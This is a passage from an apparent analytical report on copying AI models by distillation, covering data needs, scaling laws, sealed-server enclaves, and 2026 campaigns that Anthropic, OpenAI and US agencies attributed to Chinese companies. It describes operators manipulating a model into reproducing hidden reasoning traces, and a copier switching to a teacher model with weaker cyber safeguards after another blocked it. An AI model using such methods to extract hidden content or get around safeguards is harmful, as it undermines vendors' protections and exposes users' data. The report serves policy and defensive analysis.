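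The copy was trained on 1,000 examples, but the researchers put 59,029 questions to Gemini to get them. A vendor counting queries would have seen all of those questions. The researchers chose the 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, judging difficulty partly by the length of Gemini's traces. Choosing at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME result by around 30% on average. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial gain over training on the chosen 1,000.

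In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME. They picked the problems from tens of millions of candidates and used official solutions where these existed, so the result is not purely a copy of another model. In an influential interpretation of the result, they argue that if pretraining has already given a model the knowledge it needs, a few good demonstrations are enough to show it how to use that knowledge, however hard the task.

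That "if" matters a great deal. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments with a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For this model, more data kept helping, from 316 examples up to 31,600, and the paper's own datasets beat both LIMO's and an improved version of s1's. Scaling up to 1.2 million examples raised the student's AIME 2024 score from 15.0% to 69.0%, close to the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. At least in competition mathematics, more data can therefore make up for a weak base model, but it takes about a thousand times as much.

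Guha and colleagues produced the 1.2 million examples from at most about 75,000 questions by sampling 16 answers to each. This suits a customer with a flat licence, for whom good questions are scarcer than answers. They also tried many ways of removing wrong answers before training, and none clearly helped. In the s1 set, an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers correct.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored 8 points higher on a test of graduate-level science and 23 points higher on a set of engineering entrance problems. A vendor therefore can't use its model's leaderboard rank to judge how easy the model is to copy.

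### The limit set by the student's size

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a formula that would predict a student's quality in advance. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured each one's loss, the average cross-entropy when it predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better. The law they fitted is

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\, G\, R.$$

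Here $R$ depends on the student's size and training data, and $G$ on how far the teacher is ahead of the student:

$$R = \left(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\right)^{\gamma'}, \qquad G = \left(1 + r^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \tilde{L}_S}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | The student's loss after distillation |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's loss |
| $N_S$ | The student's size in parameters, not counting its token embeddings |
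| $D_S$ | The number of tokens the student trains on |
| $\tilde{L}_S$ | The loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on as many tokens |
| $A', B', \alpha', \beta', \gamma', c_0, c_1, d_1, f_1$ | Constants fitted to 697 training runs |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss, $L_T$, plus a shortfall. The factor $R$ makes the shortfall smaller as the student grows or trains on more text. The factor $G$ depends on how far the teacher is ahead of what the student could have learned alone. It is near zero when the two are close, so the student nearly matches its teacher, and it approaches one when the teacher is far ahead, so the full shortfall applies. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through $L_T$.

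Suppose a student with 200 million parameters trains on 500 billion tokens. Ordinary training would give it a loss of about 2.44. With the published constants, the law gives these results for three teachers.

| Teacher's loss | Shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.06 | 2.46 |
| 2.2 | 0.22 | 2.42 |
| 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.45 |

The middle teacher produces the best student. The strongest teacher, roughly an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens, produces a slightly worse one because the student is too small to imitate it well. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Even unlimited text would only reduce the shortfall with the strongest teacher to 0.41. A student ten times larger, trained on the same 500 billion tokens with the same teacher, falls short by just 0.07.

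These numbers don't transfer directly to a sealed server. The students began with random weights and learned from the teacher's probability for every possible token, whereas a customer would normally have only the text and would start from a trained base model. The law still explains why hardly anyone tries to copy a model from scratch. It also implies that a very small student can't match a very strong teacher, however many of the teacher's answers it trains on.

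Researchers disagree about how much the capacity gap matters in practice. They have observed it in students that train on reasoning traces, but *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) questions whether the usual tests resemble real deployment. In any case, a customer can easily avoid the problem by using a larger student. The sealed server that Google describes has eight large GPUs, and a customer who can afford that server can probably also afford to run a 32-billion-parameter model.

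### Why the base model matters most

DeepSeek's six students all trained on the same 800,000 samples, so the differences between them come mainly from what they were beforehand.

| Base model family and size | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
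| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| (DeepSeek-R1 itself) | 79.8% | 71.5% |

After training on identical data, one student model scored 29% on AIME and another scored 73%. Parameter count explains only part of the difference, because the largest Llama did slightly worse in mathematics than a Qwen model less than half its size, though it did better in science.

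A weak base model also limits how much a student can learn from even the best teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B trained on reasoning traces from three commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The student's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, though some of that gain may come from learning to write out a solution at all. On MATH, a harder test, the same training raised its score from 1.0% to between 12% and 16%, while training on questions and answers without the reasoning reached 11%. The choice of teacher changed the scores by about four points at most.

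The usual explanation is that fine-tuning mostly draws out ability the model gained in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues gave this explanation in 2023, and LIMO's developers later sharpened it. The LIMO paper cites the growth in pretraining data as the reason small fine-tuning sets began to work, noting that Llama 2 trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in all, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone.

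Elicitation is probably only part of the explanation, though. In DeepSeek's comparison, reinforcement learning on graded problems brought the 32-billion-parameter base model to only 47.0%. If the model had already held everything it needed, that practice should have raised its score further. Either R1's traces added something new, or they were a much better way of drawing out what the model already had.

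A customer who starts from a newer public model may also benefit from earlier distillation, because that model may have picked up the outputs of closed models during pretraining. When DeepSeek wanted to show that reinforcement learning could work on a model that had never seen reasoning traces, it chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model.

A strong base model also makes experiments harder to interpret. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, and the student then scored 67.8% on a set of 500 competition problems. Guha and colleagues measured 70.8% on the same test for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without distillation. The two groups may have tested under different conditions, but the student's score is still no evidence that it gained any mathematical skill from the teacher.

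How much sealing protects a vendor depends on how far its model outperforms the best open-weight model. That lead shrinks whenever a developer releases a better open model, even if the customer never queries the sealed one. A customer has no reason to copy the sealed model if an open one already does the job as well.

### Partly sealed models

A vendor can make a model easier to copy by sealing only part of it. Enclaves on ordinary processors have been slow and short of memory, so some designs keep a few layers inside the enclave and run the rest on an unprotected GPU, where the machine's owner can read them. The owner can start a copy with the exposed layers, fill in the missing ones from a similar public model, and train it on answers collected from the original model.

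In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined designs of this kind for models that run on users' own devices. They found that the exposed layers gave a copier a useful starting point. They proposed an alternative that chooses the split before training. The part outside the enclave is a publicly available model, and all the weights that the vendor trained privately stay inside.

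This reveals which base model the vendor used, though it gives away no private weights. A customer could start its student from the same base model, which makes copying easier. Google's design avoids the problem by sealing the whole model.

### Narrow copies and general ones

Zhao and colleagues distinguish general extraction, which uses a broad set of prompts to reproduce a model's overall ability, from targeted extraction, which copies one skill. The Natural Questions figures from 2023 already showed that targeted extraction is much easier. About 6,000 answers on the right subject closed most of the gap, while a far larger general set widened it.

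*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tested copying on a narrow task, predicting which parts of a document hold readers' attention. The teacher was a combination of five frontier models, whose scores the researchers collected once for 10,000 documents. They then trained Qwen3-8B on those scores with a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. Tested against the behavior of real readers, the student was statistically tied with the best single frontier model, scoring 0.007 higher with a margin of error of about 0.013 either way. It kept 90% of the teacher's advantage over a simple baseline.

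In the same project, changing the student model again helped more than adding data. Tripling the number of training documents raised the agreement between a simpler predictor, built on fixed representations of the text, and the teacher by only 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. Switching to the 8-billion-parameter student raised agreement from 0.71 to 0.88.

An insurer that wants claims letters sorted is in a similar position. The task is well defined, the inputs are plentiful, and the insurer has records to check the copy against. Writing the letters is less similar, because the student has to produce text that can be right in some respects and wrong in others, rather than a single score.

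*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* reports such uneven success in a student with fewer than a billion parameters that learned to write summaries. Its gap closure ranged from 92% for length to 12% for faithfulness to the source. Much as in 2023, the student copied the form of the answers well but not their accuracy. Very small students still seem to have this problem, even on a narrow task.

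No experiment described here produced anything close to a general copy of a leading commercial model. The reasoning students match their teachers fairly closely in mathematics and somewhat less closely in science, the fields from which their developers chose questions. To copy everything the sealed model can do, a customer would have to ask it questions covering all its abilities, and would need a base model that already contained most of the knowledge needed to answer them.

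### Long tasks with tools

The best evidence on how much data it takes to copy an agent is from mid-2026. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 complete records of GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, working through software and command-line tasks, and trained Qwen3-32B on them.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 29.1% | 54.0% |
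| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9% | 32.4% |
| BFCL (calling functions correctly) | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8% | 47.8% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 9.7% | 23.6% |
| FinanceAgent (financial analysis) | 9.3% | 44.0% |
| Average | 22.8% | 44.8% |

The average nearly doubled from the base model's, but these figures don't measure how far the student still is from the teacher. The student still failed about three in four tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on GAIA. It improved in medicine and finance even though its training tasks were software faults, Linux questions and questions about a cryptocurrency, so part of the improvement must come from general habits of using tools that carry over between fields.

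This kind of copy also takes more computing than a mathematical one. Raoof and colleagues used 160 GPU-hours for each trial with 10,000 records and an 8-billion-parameter student. If computing grows in proportion to both the number of records and the size of the student, 100,000 records and a 32-billion-parameter student would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, or roughly a month on a machine with eight such GPUs. A company that can buy a sealed server could obtain that much computing.

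It was again hard to predict which model would make the best teacher. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the tests but was the worst of five teachers. Its student averaged 11.9% on three core tests, against 18.2% for a student of GLM-4.7. This is mildly good news for vendors of closed models, although the experiment does not isolate why GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor teacher.

Among smaller students, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 of the teacher's records and then on 5,000 tasks by reinforcement learning averaged 27.9% over the seven tests. One trained on 100,000 records without reinforcement learning averaged 27.4%. The reinforcement learning took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs and needed only tasks whose results a program could check. A customer with such tasks could therefore make up for a small stock of saved answers, even after the vendor had revoked the sealed model. It is not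 yet clear that this works for larger students, since the researchers tried reinforcement learning only at the 8-billion scale.

### What transfers poorly

Rare knowledge is the hardest to copy from answers. A method for solving equations applies to thousands of problems, so a copy can learn it from a sample of them, but it can't learn about one obscure drug interaction from an answer about another. Gudibande and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that training a model to state facts it does not know may teach it to guess. A customer can work around some of these problems by letting the copy look up facts in the customer's own documents.

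Busbridge and colleagues also found that students trained only on the teacher's top choice became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, meaning they were right about as often as their confidence implied, although they had trouble with the teacher's less likely options. Sampled text falls between these cases, because many samples together reflect the teacher's uncertainty. A customer who always takes the single most likely answer loses that information.

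Different tasks are in short supply for long agentic work, and a copier gains more from a varied set of them than from unlimited queries. When Raoof and colleagues enlarged their training set from about 31,600 records to 100,000 by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, scores stopped rising. They got further by rewriting one source's 997 questions into more than 21,000 variants, which raised a 32-billion-parameter student's score by 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-Bench and by 5.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

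The student's behavior is least predictable on inputs that nobody gave the teacher. Training measures the student's errors only on the collected prompts. On other inputs, the student relies on its base model and on whichever learned habits generalize. For example, the 2023 students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they had picked up its way of declining requests. Factual accuracy did not spread in this way to subjects outside the collected data. An insurer that copied a sealed model using five years of motor claims would probably have a good tool for motor claims. If it moved into marine insurance after losing access to the sealed model, it could not collect new answers to train the copy on marine claims.

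## What large copying campaigns against hosted models show

Unlike laboratory researchers, who publish what they did, companies that copy a competitor's model have good reasons to keep quiet, so outsiders know about them mainly from the vendors whose models they queried. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a very large scale. The disclosures give a fair idea of how much text determined copiers collect, but much less idea of how good their copies became. All of them concern hosted services, where the vendor could read the prompts.

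### Anthropic's first count

Anthropic published its first count in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company had found more than 16 million exchanges, each a request to Claude and its reply, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributed them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
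| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used false accounts through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

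Anthropic caught the Chinese company MiniMax in the middle of its campaign, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other firms. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has not published the records behind these claims, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

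DeepSeek's share is surprisingly small for the best known of the three, but it is still more than twice the number of questions that Muennighoff and colleagues put to Gemini to build s1. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers rather than produce text to imitate. DeepSeek could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the number of exchanges isn't the same as the number of training examples.

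### The figure of 190 million

Anthropic published its second account in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The account covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The last column below divides each total by the number of days in its period, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
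| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The five totals add up to 189.9 million, almost twelve times the February figure. Anthropic does not publish this sum. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of it. The totals cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so the sum doesn't describe a single period. DeepSeek's total looks minor even though its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. The sum leaves out MiniMax and another company, SenseTime, because Anthropic gives no totals for them.

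A more serious problem is that the exchanges served different purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research and internal software, and Anthropic does not separate this work from the collection of training data. "About 190 million exchanges" is a reasonable summary of the traffic Anthropic attributed to these five companies, but the number of new examples for training student models must be lower, perhaps by a lot.

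Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi took prompts from their own users. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Xiaomi replayed saved conversations between its users and its own models. This gave the companies a large supply of varied, realistic questions, which researchers building agents have found harder to get than answers. The practice also exposed customers' data. According to Anthropic, the relayed requests included names, company documents and live passwords.

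SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors, which got them from services that stood between users and Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to harvest users' exchanges. A buyer of conversations never sends a request to the company that hosts the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judges that these companies may manage to stop direct attacks but will have more trouble with purchased conversations.

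### OpenAI's smaller campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign with a narrower aim. Starting in the first week of July 2026, the operators tried to obtain the reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from users. They manipulated the model into reproducing hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its stored conversations.

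The campaign OpenAI described was much smaller than Anthropic's figures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, an average of four each. That count covers only part of the campaign. By July 28, when OpenAI said it had shut the operation down, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. Because s1 needed only 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces, a vendor that looked only for huge volumes could miss a useful collection of this size.

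OpenAI says people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it isn't sure that all of the activity was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the reports are right, Anthropic's defenses shifted some of the copying to OpenAI's models.

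### The joint advisory and its dates

The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made the boldest claim in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns. They say distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

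The agencies base the word "core" on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because scale measures effort and is a poor guide to how much of the finished model came from it. The only total they give is billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, across six companies and almost two years. Large models train on trillions of tokens. Tokens from a strong teacher are more useful for training than ordinary web text, so a small share of the data could still matter a great deal, but the agencies would need other evidence to show that it did.

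Their account of DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. They say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. Most of the American models they list became available after those dates.

| Model | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
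| (DeepSeek V3, a student) | December 2024 |
| (DeepSeek R1, a student) | January 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek can't have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train a model released eight months before Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. That would explain several of the entries, but not the claim that the distillation took place by mid-2025, since GPT-5 and two of the Claude models came out after that. The most likely explanation is that somebody merged evidence about several DeepSeek models into one list.

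The agencies' section on Moonshot has two smaller oddities. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, writing the same month, says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic left out. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teacher models, but that is an OpenAI model with public weights, which Moonshot could have downloaded.

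DeepSeek may still have copied American models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. But the advisory is poor evidence about R1 in particular, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

### What the copying achieved

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most developed case that copying is worthwhile. It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that all the examples used to fine-tune R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed R1's set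 "by orders of magnitude".

A third of the total would be only 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, and the three companies did not take equal shares. Lambert's range implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to between 120 and 325 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. On these figures, copying Claude could have been central to MiniMax's work in that period but hardly to DeepSeek's, unless DeepSeek was also collecting elsewhere or Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's traffic. This conclusion does not extend to the 12.1 million exchanges of July 2026.

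CNAS also cites the companies' behavior as evidence that distillation works. They are short of computing power and compete in a brutal market, so spending so much on distillation if it didn't work would be "a remarkable strategic error". This argument is sensible, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model fits it. It establishes that the companies expected to benefit, though the benefit could have been saving time and money rather than reaching a level of ability they couldn't have reached alone. CNAS also cites Chinese researchers' remarks about a reliance on "shortcuts", and notes that China has few firms that supply the kind of expert training data American developers buy.

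Even the accusers don't put a number on the gains. Klein, an Anthropic representative quoted by Fox News, called them "meaningful" and "substantial" but said the company could not measure them precisely. The three agencies write that copying shortens development times and lowers costs, but they give no figures. In a White House memorandum of April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made more modest claims than the agencies did later. He wrote that the copiers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead make similar ones to sell more cheaply, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that the memorandum also includes the point that such models look comparable on selected benchmarks.

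The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it published its story. On September 9, China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. TechRadar reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier said Beijing takes intellectual property seriously. The ministry is right about the technique, and Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but the ministry did not address the false accounts.

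DeepSeek's paper on R1 offers a rival explanation for that model. It credits reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which needs no teacher. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) gives a broader list of causes, and separates China's own computing power, talent and data from everything it gets from the United States. The American contributions include distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, and the ordinary help that researchers get from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it may be easier to fix than the others.

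Both governments and most of the companies have a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports. It argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the limits have failed, when part of that progress came from copying American models. The argument may well be correct, but it gives Anthropic, the source of most of the numbers, a stake in what they show.

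### Why the gap to public models doesn't settle it

The gap between Chinese and American models might give some indication of distillation's effect. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with public weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models that anyone can buy. The best American model with public weights, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that models with public weights lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

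Successful copying would produce a three-month gap, since a student model can't start learning from a teacher model before the teacher is available. Good engineering without copying could also produce it. The comparison with Amazon doesn't help much, because the two companies differ in staff, budget and priorities as well as in what they are accused of.

The pattern across subjects is just as ambiguous. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and software than in abstract puzzles. This might be because those skills are easier to distil, or because Chinese developers put their limited resources into skills that customers pay for. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. American vendors guard those abilities more closely, so copiers may have collected less, but Chinese developers may also have worked on them less. Raschka and Epoch AI used different tests at different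 times, so the difference between their gaps would not be meaningful.

Comparing accused Chinese companies with innocent ones wouldn't isolate the effect of copying either. Once one company releases a model that gained from an American teacher model, others can legally distil from the released model, and the gains spread to developers who never sent a request to Claude.

A clean test of the effect of distillation would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outside analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A natural experiment may come sooner if American companies slow down, a scenario tilmanr and Schaeffer consider. If Chinese progress depends on copying, it should then slow as well, after a delay, but if it comes from domestic research, it would continue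 and the gap between American and Chinese models would close.

The size of the gap matters more than its cause to the customer of a sealed model, because the gap limits what a copy can add to a public model. Raschka measures the three-month gap from the best closed models on sale. Google's sealed server runs Gemini 2.5 Flash, which public models have probably already overtaken on many tasks. Copying would do more harm to a vendor that puts its newest model on customers' servers.

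### Whether safeguards pass to the copy

Vendors train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. The accusers say that a copy loses these safeguards, and they have grown more certain over time without publishing a measurement. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The White House went further in its memorandum, saying that distillation lets copiers deliberately remove security protocols, according to the Washington Examiner.

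A copy is likely to lose some safeguards because part of a hosted model's protection is separate software, such as the classifiers Anthropic uses to block dangerous biology requests. That software is not in the model's weights, and a student model trained on ordinary answers cannot learn it. But if the collected answers include refusals, the student can learn to refuse, as the students that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 did. So "do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule. What a copy inherits depends on which answers the copier keeps and on any later retraining.

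Anthropic also reports, from its own research, that a model distilled from a leading one can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which a student model can apply to any field. The finding is plausible and worrying, but readers can't check it because Anthropic gives neither the size of the effect nor a description of the experiment.

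Its account of Zhipu is better evidence, but about how a teacher model's safeguards affect what a copier can collect. Zhipu wanted the cybersecurity skills of leading American models before the release of GLM 5.3, and built practice problems from public lists of software flaws. It first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable 5, but that model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu gave up on it. Anthropic observed employees switching to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Opus 4.6 mostly graded the other model's answers. Safeguards on a teacher can therefore keep some skills out of the training data, at least until the copier finds a teacher with weaker safeguards. The episode doesn't show whether GLM 5.3 itself refuses dangerous requests.

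NIST, the US standards agency, evaluated finished models from DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in security as well as performance. The evaluation compares products from different developers, so it can't show that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek might have built equally weak safeguards without a teacher. To isolate the cause, someone would have to test the same student model for refusals before and after distillation, with and without the teacher's refusals in the training data.

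On a sealed server, a vendor can put both kinds of protection inside the enclave. A classifier there would stop the customer from collecting certain answers, as Fable's safeguards did with Zhipu, but it would have no control over a finished copy.

### One known customer with no one watching

CNAS sorts the signs of copying into four groups: the content of the prompts, the identity of the account, the network the requests come from, and behavior over time. The Chinese companies hid their identity and network behind proxy services. They could not hide their prompts, because the model had to process them, and the prompts helped reveal the copying. With a sealed server, by contrast, the vendor knows the customer but can't read the prompts.

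When a company uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, its requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the models' developers. CNAS warns that a developer may then see little or none of the copying. Amazon can still see the traffic and act on it, but when a model runs on a customer's own server, there is no intermediary to do so.

A customer with a sealed model has already bought access, so it doesn't need 24,000 accounts, stolen cards or a chain of resellers. It gets realistic prompts from its ordinary work, as Moonshot and Xiaomi got them from their users. It also needs much less than those companies, which were building general models to compete with the best in the world. An insurer, for example, only wants a model that handles claims. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges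 than the campaigns collected.

In other ways, a customer copying a sealed model is worse off than someone copying a hosted one. It can't move to a new model within a day of release, as MiniMax did, because it gets only what the vendor installs. If the vendor ends the contract, it can't quickly return under another name. It has an address and assets, and the vendor can usually take it to court, so a lawsuit threatens it far more than it threatens an anonymous proxy operator abroad. For a bank or a hospital, the threat of a lawsuit may be the strongest deterrent, provided the vendor finds out about the copying.

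The main difficulty for a vendor is detecting the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered these campaigns by looking at requests on their own systems, and Anthropic also compared activity across thousands of accounts. As with the purchased conversations, a customer with a sealed server could also sell its saved answers to a company that has never dealt with the vendor. None of the campaigns disclosed in 2026 involved a sealed server, but this is only weak evidence that such copying is rare, because a vendor would have had few ways to notice it.

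## How volume limits would work on a sealed server

The vendor of a sealed model usually can't read the prompts, but it writes the program that runs in the enclave, and that program can count tokens. It could stop answering after a certain number in a day, or in total. Such a limit reveals nothing about the customer's work, so a bank or a hospital would probably accept it more readily than any kind of monitoring. The limit protects the vendor only if a copier needs many more tokens than an honest customer does.

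### How long it takes to collect a training set

A rough estimate needs four assumptions.

1. The copier wants 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.
2. An example averages 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace. This may be slightly high, since Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's fine-tuning set works out at about 8,000 each.
3. The server writes 14,800 tokens a second, the rate that DeepSeek reported in 2025 for a machine with eight GPUs.
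4. The server runs day and night, and everything it writes goes into the training set.

The collection time is then

$$\frac{800{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \text{ tokens}}{14{,}800 \times 86{,}400 \text{ tokens per day}} = \frac{8.0 \text{ billion}}{1.28 \text{ billion per day}} \approx 6.3 \text{ days}.$$

For comparison, Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's whole service wrote 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. At that rate, it would write 8 billion in a little over an hour.

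The speed is the least certain assumption. The figure of 14,800 is DeepSeek's result as reported in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which compares it with results from SGLang, an open program for running language models. It comes from a group of 18 servers that only wrote answers while other servers read the prompts. A sealed server may have to do both jobs alone. In LMSYS's own test, nine servers working as one group each wrote 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times the rate of servers in a simpler arrangement in pairs. The paired servers therefore wrote about 4,300 each, and at that speed the training set takes three weeks.

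Most of the available figures for larger models from 2026 are lower still. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on servers with H20 GPUs, an older and weaker chip. Lambda, a GPU rental company, tested the same model on a single newer server. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives a result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. By contrast, NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* claims a maximum of over 30,000 tokens a second for R1 on one server with its Blackwell chips.

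| Model | Eight-GPU server | Tokens written per second | Tokens per day | Time for 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
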